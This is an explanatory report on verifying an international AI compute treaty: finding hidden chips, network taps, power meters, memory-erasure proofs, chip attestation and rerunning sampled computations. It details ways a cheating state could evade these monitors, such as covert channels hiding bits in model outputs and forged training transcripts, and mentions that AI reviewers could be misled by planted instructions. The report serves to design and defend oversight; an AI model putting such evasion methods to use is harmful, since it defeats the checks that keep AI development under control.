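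Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Groups of fewer than 1,000 chips would generally have to move into larger buildings, and their owners would use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues see no other workable option at present except destroying existing chips, because these are not secure enough for inspectors to monitor remotely.

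Under the expected timetable, governments would secure the largest sites first. States would have all groups of more than 10,000 H100s under monitoring on the first day, and all groups above 1,000 by the tenth day. Groups above 100 would follow by day 100, and the remaining groups above 16 would take up to two years. This timetable conflicts with Article V, which gives states only 120 days to gather every group above 16. A government making an honest effort could therefore miss the deadline, and inspectors would struggle to distinguish its delay from deliberate concealment.

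Gathering chips also makes them easier to destroy. The draft counts this as an advantage, since a state that expects others to disable its data centres has less reason to break out of the treaty. But the same state might see the register as a list of targets for its rivals and leave some chips off it as insurance, even if it had no plans to use them for training.

### Searching for chips already sold

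To find chips that a state has not declared, inspectors would depend on physical signs, paper records and people. Satellites can look for physical signs without the state's permission. AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the cooling equipment often reveals a large data centre. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider infrared images particularly promising because this heat is hard to mask (*Verification methods for international AI agreements*). Aircraft can take sharper pictures from better angles, but a state can refuse them entry to its airspace.

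Another sign of a data centre is steady electricity use, since it draws roughly the same power around the clock while most commercial buildings use less at night. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. Aluminium smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night, so inspectors can use a steady load only to decide which sites to check. They also need the electricity company's records, and a state can avoid creating any by generating its own power off the grid.

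How well these methods work depends on the size of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes, using figures for H100-class chips.

| Chips | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of this size | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those of a hospital or hotel | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
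| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Sales records can help to find AI chips even in a building that doesn't look like a data centre. Chipmakers and server companies know who bought their products over the past few years, and customs data can show that a country imports more chips than its declared sites could use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) points out that data centres also need many other specialised components, so those suppliers' documents could expose a site. However, the buyer named in these records is often a shell company or a reseller, and the records are better evidence of who bought a chip than of where it is.

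The people who build and run a hidden site may also report it. The model for rewarding them is a US securities regulator's programme that pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties resulting from their information. Three people who reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds received $83 million, according to Wasil and colleagues. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to pay the same percentages for reports of chip smuggling, according to Mangalorean.com's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill still needed House approval. Rewards help only people who can safely claim them, and an engineer at a secret military site in an authoritarian state might risk his life by reporting it.

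Spies and intercepted communications can fill some of the gaps, but outsiders can hardly judge how many. A training run's heavy traffic stays on the data centre's internal network, so someone intercepting communications from outside would pick up little of it. Baker and colleagues accept that inspections and the related methods would have difficulty with a site that has strong security and is well hidden, for instance under water.

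### How many chips are unaccounted for

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, studied which part of a treaty would fail first as thresholds came down. They split the treaty's task into three parts: preventing chips at monitored sites from being used to break the rules ("escape"), preventing new chips from reaching unmonitored sites ("uncontrolled acquisition"), and detecting the hidden capacity that already exists.

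Koopmanschap and Barten then compared eight proposals, including the MIRI draft and the papers by Wasil, Baker, Harack, and Scher and Thiergart. The other three were *Building the Pause Button*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Seven of the eight call for inspectors at monitored sites, and seven for a register of chip locations. Six would use satellites to look for hidden sites, while the other two, *Building the Pause Button* and *Keep the Future Human*, include no measure for finding them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that researchers have concentrated on monitoring known chips and paid less attention to acquisition and detection.

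Koopmanschap and Barten's figures for what public sources can reveal come from Epoch AI, which combined permits, company documents and satellite images. Epoch located the facilities that hold about 15% of the 20.2 million chips, or roughly 3 million. It looked only for large, visible sites, so a wider search would find more. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a thousand sites of 1,000 chips each.

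The estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or some 10,000 H100-class chips, rests on a single analysis, in which a computer program classified satellite images of buildings. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that four misses cannot establish that smaller sites are undetectable, and that intelligence agencies may do better than a public research project. Scher and colleagues similarly think intelligence services can probably find sites of around 10,000 H100s, but they call the prospects at 1,000 "unclear" and expect serious difficulty below 100.

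The 1,000-chip site is therefore ten times too small for satellites to detect reliably, although it can break MIRI's limit in a month. If the state that declared 200,000 chips hid its other 30,000 in one building, they would draw at least 30 MW, three times the minimum for reliable satellite detection. Spreading them across thirty buildings of 1,000 chips each would make every site too small to detect reliably, but the state would have to run thirty secret projects.

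All this assumes that nobody has disguised the buildings. If a state conceals its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could not rule out hidden facilities with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They say these estimates are very uncertain. Vibration or noise sensors might confirm that machinery is running underground, but they have to be near the site, so inspectors must already suspect it.

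### Is hidden capacity the weakest part?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden capacity is the sub-problem most likely to become intractable as thresholds fall. Smaller sites give off weaker signals and resemble more of the buildings around them. Inspectors can insist that a state switch off a declared site they cannot monitor, and they can have production halted at a factory whose chips they cannot track, but they have no such last resort for a site they have not found.

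The lower the treaty's compute limit for training runs, the smaller the sites inspectors would have to find. The four proposals that set a limit put it between 10²⁴ FLOP, in the MIRI draft, and 10²⁷, in those by Miotti and Aguirre, and would ban runs above it. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would need about 80 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and one with 100,000 chips would need more than nine months. At that limit, inspectors would mainly have to find sites that even a determined state would struggle to hide, whereas at 10²⁴ they would have to find sites that satellites miss.

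Other parts of the treaty might also fail sooner, so Koopmanschap and Barten's ranking, though convincing about what is technically hardest, is less convincing as a forecast of what would fail first. They assume that states have already put the controls on known and new chips into place, and they leave out legal obstacles, sovereignty and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Their plan for declared sites begins with inspectors who have constant physical access to the chips. If Beijing or Washington refused that access, monitoring of declared sites would fail at any threshold, long before anyone had to search for hidden chips. The smuggling cases raise similar doubts about new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking works equally well at every threshold because inspectors follow each chip individually, but they concede that a cheat can divert chips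 more easily when it needs fewer of them.

Detection need not be certain to deter a state from cheating. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each year of finding any one hidden site. If a state runs thirty such sites and the chances are independent, the probability that inspectors find at least one within a year is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The chances would not be fully independent, since good security at one site probably means good security at the others, but splitting up a large hidden stock of chips still increases the risk of discovery. A state that needs only one site, as it would under MIRI's limit, faces only a 10% risk each year. With that site, it could train a model in about three months using slightly more computation than DeepSeek-V3 required. This would breach the treaty but would not necessarily give the state a lead.

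Even if inspectors track every new chip, so that nobody can replenish a hidden stock as its chips wear out, better algorithms could make that stock more capable over time. Suppose a hidden site of 1,000 chips loses a fifth of them each year, so that about 410 still work after four years. If algorithms meanwhile improve by the factor of three a year that MIRI cites, each remaining chip could do the work of 81 original ones, and the site could train a model that would have needed about 33,000 chips at the start. The stock would become less capable only if the treaty also slowed research into algorithms enough for the chips to wear out faster than the algorithms improved.

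## Recording what the chips are used for

After counting the chips at a declared site, inspectors would need a record of what the chips are used for that the prover cannot falsify and that does not reveal the prover's secrets. No existing device produces such a record. Researchers have designed some instruments that monitor chips from outside and others that would be built into them, and many expect a treaty to need several at once.

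### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers.

| Layer | What it relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip's own record of its activity | Inspectors have to trust the chip's suppliers |
| Network taps | Data passing along the cables | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
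| Analogue sensors | Physical measurements such as power use | Someone has to work out what the declared work should have consumed |
| Whistleblowers | Employees who report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other states cannot easily check the evidence |

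The group thinks any one layer, fully developed, could verify compliance alone, but it wants several because each could fail. Suppose three layers each miss a certain violation half the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it only one time in eight. If all three depend on chips from one manufacturer, a single hidden flaw could defeat them together, and the chance of missing the violation could stay near one half. When layers rely on different evidence, a prover has to defeat each one separately, for example by both silencing its engineers and falsifying the power readings.

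States could start with the three layers that depend on people, since these need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress. They also warn that monitoring can expose secrets and concentrate power, so they would confine it to sites that use thousands of chips for months.

### How a network tap works

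In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), MIRI researcher Naci Cankaya drafts a complete system built mainly around network taps. It is designed for the hardest case, in which the prover and verifier are hostile states. A tap would sit on every cable that connects the AI chips to the outside world. The tap's design comes from an earlier paper by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). Cankaya published the system overview as a working draft and asked specialists to point out its mistakes.

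When a customer sends a question to a model at a monitored site, the question arrives encrypted, and a machine at the entrance decrypts it. The tap sits just behind that machine, so the question and the answer pass through it in readable form.

The tap must first remove places where the prover could hide a message. Data travels in packets, and each packet has a header with technical fields, some of which can hold almost any value. A component called an active warden overwrites these fields with random numbers. If either side chose the numbers alone, it could use them to send messages, so the two sides generate them together. Each picks a number and sends the other a commitment to it, then both reveal their numbers. If the prover picked 1011 and the verifier 0110, the warden writes a 1 wherever the two differ, which gives 1101. The result is unpredictable as long as one side chose at random.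 The warden also holds packets back briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a message too.

A second processor hashes the contents of each group of packets, and the tap signs the hashes and sends them to the verifier. A busy cable might carry 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) per second. If the tap made one 32-byte hash for every megabyte, the verifier would receive 0.4 megabytes per second, about 0.003% of the traffic, and could not read any of the traffic itself. The parties would have to agree on the size of the groups, and researchers have not settled what it should be.

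The verifier relies on this processor, so the prover has reason to suspect that it sends more than hashes. The fibre to the verifier therefore runs through an optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light and gives the prover an identical copy. The prover recalculates the hashes from its own data and checks that they match. The prover also passes the hashes through its own device, which evens out their timing. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that this device has not changed them. Each side records the arrival times itself, since even the last digits of a timestamp could hide information.

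The prover keeps the plain data and writes a list, or manifest, of what the hashes cover. For example, hashes 5,000 to 5,040 might cover one answer to one customer. Months later the verifier can pick those hashes, and the prover must then bring the data to guarded computers inside the data centre. These computers check the data by methods such as rerunning the computation. Missing data would count as a failed check.

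The prover would have to store a lot of data. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a model sends its answer in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word, each with about 200 bytes of formatting. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens per second, the site would send out about 80 gigabytes per second, or 7 petabytes a day. Most of that is repetitive formatting, and they expect storage to cost a negligible share of the data centre's budget.

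### What could still get past the tap

A tap on the outside cables makes it hard to get the results of a forbidden computation out of the building, but does not prevent the computation itself. It is better suited to enforcing a ban on large training runs than a cap on capabilities research, because a model's weights may fill a terabyte, while the result of a secret experiment may be a single number.

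The biggest leak that Cankaya and colleagues found is in the model's answers. A computer that reruns an answer may get slightly different numbers, and if the verifier tolerates such differences, a prover can hide about a tenth of a bit in each token. At the site with 200,000 chips, that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a terabyte in less than three days. This estimate assumes the worst case, in which every chip is busy and the prover controls every answer. The leak would shrink towards zero if checkers could reproduce answers exactly.

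Other leaks are far smaller. A prover could fake hardware failures and encode a message in the moment each answer breaks off. The group expects about 96 genuine failures a day at such a site, which would let the prover leak roughly 1,000 bits a day. At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take more than 20 million years.

The design also assumes that the chips have no other way to communicate. Radio signals, sound and small fluctuations on the power line can carry data out of a building. Cankaya thinks eliminating these channels is unrealistic but that enclosures, filters and jamming could hold them below a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, sending a terabyte would take about 250 years. The tap does not limit what the prover sends into the data centre, because customers' questions can contain almost anything.

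### Why retrofit existing chips

Cankaya wants a system that technicians could add to existing data centres within weeks or months of an agreement, because new AI hardware takes years to design and deliver and millions of chips are already in use. He expects governments and companies to accept monitoring only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

Taps on the outside cables would easily meet that target. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that they would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's total cost. The estimate depends on how much traffic enters and leaves a real AI data centre, which outsiders do not know. Taps on the cables between machines inside the building would cost 0.2% to 1.5% of the total, and would probably record only random samples because these cables carry so much more data.

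Whether a treaty needs the internal taps depends on whether it has to monitor the serving of models or their training. A few hundred chips can serve a large model on their own, so inspectors could treat each such group as a sealed unit and tap only the cables that lead out of it. Training joins many groups together, so inspectors would have to seal off everything involved, possibly the whole building, or tap the fast internal cables.

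Similar equipment already exists for other purposes. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its trading traffic, and telephone companies use taps for court-ordered surveillance. Those owners trust their own taps, but the treaty version has to work between enemies. Nobody has built that version, though Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 megabits per second, some 2,500 times slower than one 100-gigabit cable. Other researchers have built a warden that runs at full speed, but it uses a programmable network switch, which is more complicated than a device a treaty should depend on. Cankaya's group thinks a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

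Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers have mostly agreed on a first version of this approach. It would use add-on devices outside the chips and a small, closely guarded set of computers to check the records.

### Power meters

Chips use electricity whatever they compute, so a power meter provides evidence that does not depend on the network. Inspectors would add up the energy that the declared work should have needed and compare it with the meter reading. For example, 100,000 H100s are estimated to draw 130 MW. If a site of that size drew 130 MW but its declared work explained only 110 MW, it would have to account for the other 20 MW, which is enough to run about 15,000 chips.

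The method depends on an accurate estimate of how much power the declared work needs. If the estimate can be off by 10%, a prover could overstate the power needed by 13 MW and use 10,000 chips for something else. Those chips would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, so power meters, like Dean and Larsen's audits, could not enforce it. Power meters could support a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, which the same chips would take about 290 days to reach.

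The pattern of power consumption over time may also show what kind of work is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites programs that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using power readings and other measurements from a cooperative data centre. Researchers have not systematically tested such programs against operators who disguise their work. Ansari also found no published study of how often power readings would wrongly suggest training, which a treaty body would need to know before accusing anyone.

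Power readings reveal less about a company's methods than network data does. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the organisers' account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers that May, describes this as a possible advantage between states that want to protect their secrets. It also notes that measurements from outside may be harder to manipulate than reports from chips in a building that an adversary controls.

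### Cameras and limits on cables

Someone could defeat the taps and meters by unplugging them or carrying a disk out of the building. In Cankaya's design, the verifier continuously monitors the outer perimeter, the tap cabling, and everyone who enters the building and the equipment they touch. Other sensors detect suspicious radio signals and sounds. They send the verifier only an alarm, so it cannot use them to eavesdrop. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes linking tamper-evident cameras and access logs with signed statements from the machines, so that an outside auditor could check the state of the building and its software together.

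Inspectors could also slow large training runs by limiting how much data may pass between racks. Suppose a rack of 72 chips produces 2,000 tokens per chip per second, with 200 bytes of formatting per token. It needs to send about 29 megabytes per second, so it could serve its customers normally under a limit of 30 megabytes per second. To train a trillion-weight model jointly with other racks, it might have to send a one-terabyte update every few seconds, and each update would take more than nine hours at that limit.

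The limit becomes less effective as training methods improve. Ansari cites research in which training needed a hundred times less data exchange, which would cut the nine hours to under six minutes. Ansari also cites a training run whose machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Developers have used such methods for models with up to 10 billion weights, but it is unclear how well they would work for the largest models. A site that produces video would also need a much higher limit than one that produces text. Ansari rates limits imposed by external network equipment as achievable in the near term but calls limits built into the chips speculative.

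### Checking what is in memory

A secret training run has to store its half-finished model somewhere. The verifier could therefore order the prover to erase a machine's memory periodically and then load only declared software and models. To prove the erasure, the prover fills the whole memory with random-looking data, and the verifier asks for the contents of randomly chosen places. If the machine returns them all promptly, it has no room left for anything else. A prover that kept back 1% of the memory would have only a 5% chance of passing 300 such checks.

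The engineering firm Amodo tested this method in 2026. According to Amodo's *Memory Wipes*, sending enough random data to fill a rack would take two to three hours over a standard fast link. Amodo instead had the machine generate the data itself from a short starting value, using a long series of hashes that each depend on earlier ones.

A prover could therefore cheat by keeping only the starting value and recalculating whatever the verifier asks for. A strict deadline for answering prevents this. Amodo assumed that a question and its answer take one millisecond to travel back and forth, in which time the test processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes. The firm therefore filled the memory only with values that would take at least 65,536 hashes to recalculate. Most hashes in the series do not meet that standard, so the machine has to compute and discard them. In an early version, it had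 to calculate about 2,000 times as many values as it stored, and filling 130 gibibytes would have taken 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller parts and working on them simultaneously made the process far faster.

Amodo erased more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, as well as an attached drive. It then measured the method's speed on a server with Nvidia H200 chips and scaled up the results. It estimates that erasing one server of Nvidia's newer GB200 type would take about 43 minutes, not counting its disks. If inspectors required this daily, the server would lose 3% of its working time.

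Disks are much slower. Amodo's test drive had an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged about 160 mebibytes per second, and filling one terabyte took an hour and 35 minutes. Filling the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours. Amodo may be able to shorten this by filling several disks at once, and it is also considering data centres that keep their disks away from the chips.

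Inspectors would also have to erase every connected machine at the same time, or the prover could move data between them. Amodo has not yet found a way to erase the memory in network switches. Inspectors could use timing to tell whether an answer came from the machine or its neighbour, because fetching data from another server adds one or two millionths of a second. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that an instrument on the network can measure this difference.

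Despite these gaps, memory checks may make it possible to monitor data centres without adding much hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Baker proposed at the workshop using timed memory questions or proofs of erasure as the basis for showing what a data centre is doing.

### Attestation and meters inside the chip

The AI chips could also report on their own work, and Nvidia's H100 already has some of the necessary features. Nvidia burns a private key into each chip during manufacture. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries Nvidia's signature. A verifier can then send it a random number, and the chip signs that number together with hashes of the software it has loaded. If the hashes match those of approved software, this signed attestation is evidence that the chip is running it. The random number prevents the prover from replaying an old answer.

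An attestation could show that a machine has loaded the model that safety testers examined, and not a modified version. Companies might want this even without a treaty, to protect their models from dishonest employees. But *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that current versions of the feature are generally unsuitable for large training runs and for the biggest models, which take up several terabytes. The feature protects customers who share a machine from each other, but its designers did not expect the owner to attack the chip. Researchers have repeatedly defeated similar protections in Intel processors by finding new ways to extract their secrets.

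For a compute threshold, the most useful addition would be a usage meter that counts operations. A site's total does not prove a violation, so the chip's signed readings would need to link each operation to a job without counting the same work twice.

Ansari compares three ways to build a meter. One is to adapt the counters that the H100 already has for operations, memory use and power. This would cost least, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's basic software. Another is to scatter about 10,000 tiny security circuits across the chip. Together they would occupy less than 1% of an H100, and an attacker would have to defeat many of them. Ansari doubts that such small circuits have room for enough protection against someone who measures their power use or disturbs their voltage.

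The remaining option is a secure processor next to the AI chip, as in the FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) proposal. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposed an open-source mechanism that every party could examine and that would resist tampering even by states. Ansari describes a later version in which the secure processor and the AI chip share a sealed enclosure, and all instructions and data pass through the processor on their way in or out. The processor can therefore count operations, record hashes of the training data and sign statements about the work. If someone breaks the seal, it erases its keys and can disable the chip permanently. It could also enforce an operating licence, and several states might have to approve changes to its software.

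Baker and colleagues class FlexHEG with the network taps because its processor sits outside the AI chip. It could monitor more than a tap at the edge of the building, but everything the chip does would depend on it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible, though they accept that early versions may be less secure. They also doubt that states would let a chip determine compliance automatically, partly because governments would see this as a violation of sovereignty.

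### Ratings for twenty mechanisms

Ansari collected 20 mechanisms from the literature and rated them on a four-point scale, taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Some mechanisms appear in more than one row because they have both an easy version and a harder one.

| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' records; recognising training at cooperative sites; coarse power readings; trade data | Physical inspection | Refusing cloud access; export controls; reporting of large runs |
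| Near term | Recognising training despite evasion; identity checks on cloud customers; location checks by software; chip registers | Attestation with existing commercial chips | Limits on external networks; controls on chipmaking supplies |
| Needs research and development | Usage meters in the chip | Attestation of the work done; attestation that resists states; proof of training; FlexHEG | Off switches; remote disabling; licences enforced by hardware |
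| Speculative | None | Training runs that start only with several parties' signatures | Limits built into chips' links; political acceptance of remote disabling |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. The table supports this conclusion for mechanisms inside the chip but does not settle it for the retrofitted system, because the 20 mechanisms do not include network taps at the edge of a site or proofs of memory erasure. The ratings are also one researcher's reading of published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret.

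### Comparing the two routes

The biggest difference is how long monitoring inside the chip would take to introduce. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure mechanisms for their chips, and that another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. If work began at the end of 2026, monitoring inside the chip would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. During those years, older chips would still need add-on devices unless their owners replaced the chips. States might also lose the leverage they need to impose the new designs if more countries learn to make advanced chips.

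A meter inside the chip could be much less intrusive than a tap, because it might report only a total. A tap records everything that crosses the cable, including customers' private conversations, and this creates a risk even though the prover keeps the data. Cankaya accepts this risk because he thinks totals reveal too little. He wants inspectors to be able to check that a site runs only approved models and never uses them for banned purposes, and they need the text that goes in and out to do so. Cruder records could be enough for a treaty that only banned runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

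Baker and colleagues think built-in features could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error, because they are part of the chip that does the computation. But they require the verifier to trust a chip that its rival may have designed, manufactured or had in its possession for years. The add-on devices raise the same problem of trust, though they can be much simpler.

### When neither side trusts the other's chips

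No one can prove that an advanced chip lacks a hidden function. Researchers have shown that a factory can plant a weakness by changing only the chemical impurities in the silicon. This leaves the circuit's layout unchanged, and even an electron microscope will almost never reveal it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of methods for verifying how a chip was made, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Nuclear arms controllers have worked on a similar problem for three decades, because they want to measure a warhead without learning its design. Cankaya notes that they have produced only the simplest mutually trusted electronics.

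His main reply is to let each side use its own chips and compare the results. At the tap, the verifier's processor calculates the hashes and the prover's processor recalculates them. The prover, the verifier and a third party would each supply a guarded computer to examine the records, built from different parts and running different software. Splitters would give all three computers the same data, and no result could leave the room until their results matched. To send out a secret or a false verdict, an attacker would have to corrupt all the machines in the same way.

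Comparison does not stop every leak. A corrupt machine can be programmed to disagree, and the resulting interruption reveals one bit to an outside observer. If the parties tolerated ten such faults a day, the verifier could learn up to 3,650 bits a year. That is far less than a model's weights but could be enough for a short secret, such as a password. The parties would have to agree on a maximum number of faults and investigate any machine that exceeded it.

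The parts that both sides must trust would be simple enough to inspect. An optical splitter can be two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. One-way links could use a laser at one end and a light sensor at the other, with nothing that could send a signal back. The tap's processors would do one fixed job and accept no new programs. For more complicated tasks, a small trusted device could supervise a fast untrusted one. In an earlier project, TrustGuard, researchers built such a supervisor from only 3,543 lines of hardware description code, few enough that engineers could hope to prove it correct mathematically.

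Physical security has to cover the risks that other safeguards leave. Seals and sensors can make tampering visible, and Ansari argues that this is all a treaty needs. A state with a specialised laboratory can open and alter a single chip, but altering thousands would be implausibly expensive, and inspectors could find the damage by sampling chips at random. A hidden flaw that a state inserts at the factory is more dangerous because it affects every chip in a production run and leaves no broken seal. Cankaya doubts that seals alone will ever suffice against a highly capable adversary, so he wants cameras, sensors and possibly guards from several backgrounds who watch each other.

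He also argues that the defence can be imperfect because a state that cheats under a treaty wants to stay hidden, so it has to avoid every tap, meter and inspector each time to keep the verifier from catching it even once. The argument is sound but incomplete, as he concedes that a state could practise on a copy of the system in secret and attack the real one only when confident of success.

These replies largely answer the fear that the verifier's equipment will be used to steal secrets, since the prover sees a copy of everything that leaves. They are weaker against a prover that cheats inside its own building. The verifier does not have to trust the prover's AI chips, but every signal from them must pass through a tap. That depends on constant access to the building, which the host state could withdraw at any time. Cankaya has also not settled how to install the taps securely, how to power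 them or where to put the verifier's end of the link.

### What engineers have tested

Most of the technical parts exist separately, but nobody has publicly shown a complete system that survived a serious attack. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with rerunning, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo is also testing whether splitters work on the fastest cables inside a data centre, where splitting the light weakens the signal.

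Lucid Computing, a company that develops location and power checks for AI chips, has announced a test in which outsiders will try to break such a system. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute. The system would check where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. The institute will plan the attacks without telling Lucid what they are, and the results will be public even if the system fails. Lucid hopes to estimate computation from power readings with an error of no more than 10%, and to detect excess network traffic and when chips are moved without authorisation. The project is due to last 18 months, and Lucid has not yet reported results.

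According to Lucid Computing, a progress report by Amodo rates secure tap installation, physical security and the protection of the computers that rerun samples "not on track". Work on attacking those computers to find their weaknesses has not begun. Lucid says of its own project, "this is not a treaty-grade verification stack."

Sixteen H100s is also the most that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep without declaring them. The example site, with 100,000 chips, is more than 6,000 times larger. If inspectors sealed its chips into groups of 256, they would need about 390 monitored units and would have to check that technicians had installed every tap correctly and that no cable bypassed one. According to Lucid, the number of devices and the need to check their installation are the hardest parts of scaling up, and nobody has solved them.

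## Checking the records by rerunning samples

A prover can commit to a false record, so inspectors would test the records by repeating a small part of the recorded computation on a computer they trust and comparing the results. Most current designs use this method rather than zero-knowledge proofs, which still require far more computing than the work they check. Cankaya tentatively puts rerunning first and treats the proofs as an option for when they become practical.

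### Shavit's protocol

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gave the method its present form by proposing a way to check rules on large training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model trained with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.) During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory and updates them at every step. Under the proposal, the chip's firmware would pause at random moments, copy those weights to the prover's storage and keep a hash of them. The moments must be random because the prover could otherwise load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

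The prover would also keep what Shavit calls a training transcript. It contains the settings of the run, the data in the order the model received them, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. The verifier would receive only hashes of the transcript.

Inspectors would then read the stored hashes from randomly chosen chips, and for each hash the prover would have to produce a training transcript that leads to the hashed weights. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, a trusted computer loads the earlier checkpoint, trains the model on the recorded data for the recorded number of steps, and checks that the weights end up close to the later checkpoint. If the transcript passes, the same computer can use it to check that the run followed the treaty's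 rule, for example by adding up the FLOP.

Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine if each chip took a snapshot every ten days on average. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, a 90% chance of catching a violation within 30 days of its end would require examining about 3,000 chips a year if the limit were 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 60 if it were 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That probability applies to runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit is not evidence of a violation.

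Shavit could not complete the protocol's test for forged transcripts. He borrowed the rerunning of segments from "proof of learning", a method for showing who trained a model, and other researchers have since produced false transcripts that pass that method's original test. A state cheating on a treaty would be a stronger forger, because it has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to use more computing on the forgery than it used to train the model.

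Shavit suggests several ways to make forgery harder. Every run would have to start from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a short number, so that a prover could not present the end of a long run as a short run. The prover could also commit to its data and settings before training, before it can know which weights the snapshots will capture. Committing to data in advance is difficult in reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its data during training. The verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does.

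Later designs take the commitments from network taps, which need no new chips and also cover inference. But a tap at the edge of a site would miss a training run whose results stay inside, while one of Shavit's snapshots could detect it.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a tap committed to hashes 5,000 to 5,040 in March, and the prover lists them as covering one answer to one customer. In June the verifier picks these hashes at random and, in Cankaya's design, sends them over a one-way optical link into a sealed room at the prover's data centre. The prover then loads the question, the answer and the details needed to repeat the work, such as the model, the software versions and the number of requests the chips were handling together.

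The room contains the three guarded computers supplied by the prover, the verifier and a third party. Each one hashes the data and compares the result with the March commitment. It then runs the recorded model on the recorded question to check that it gets the recorded answer, and applies the treaty's rule, for example by checking that the model is on an approved list. If all three verdicts match, the computers send the verdict out of the room over a link that both governments can read. When nothing is wrong, the message contains only the hashes that the verifier asked about. Otherwise it might also identify the suspicious data, but only by their hashes.

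A prover that cannot produce the data, or whose data do not match the hashes, fails the audit outright. If the rerun gives a different answer, the prover may have lied, but may also have recorded a setting wrongly or suffered a technical fault. If the three computers disagree, nothing leaves the room. Either a different answer or a disagreement among the computers would lead to an investigation.

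For a training run, the computers would load a checkpoint and a stretch of training data instead of a question. In both cases, the verifier can recheck old records later with better software, so a prover that disguises its work in 2027 would have to guess what inspectors could detect in 2030.

Inspectors can automate mechanical checks, such as adding up FLOP or looking up a model on a list, but deciding whether a conversation was part of a banned use, such as a fraud campaign, takes judgment. Cankaya would give this job to AI reviewers inside the room. The text under review could contain instructions meant to mislead them, and he lists making them resistant to such manipulation among the unsolved problems.

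### Protecting secrets during the check

The checking computers have to process the prover's weights and its customers' conversations in readable form. Shavit proposed a "trusted cluster" with no outside connection or permanent storage, run by a neutral party or overseen by both sides. If the two sides cannot agree on a machine, they can use Cankaya's arrangement of three computers whose results have to match.

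Each of the three still needs AI chips to rerun a large model. Cankaya would put these untrusted chips under the control of a small trusted device. The device gives the chips the question but not the answer that the prover recorded, then compares the two answers itself. A corrupted chip could fake a match if it had the recorded answer, but without it the chip has to do the computation.

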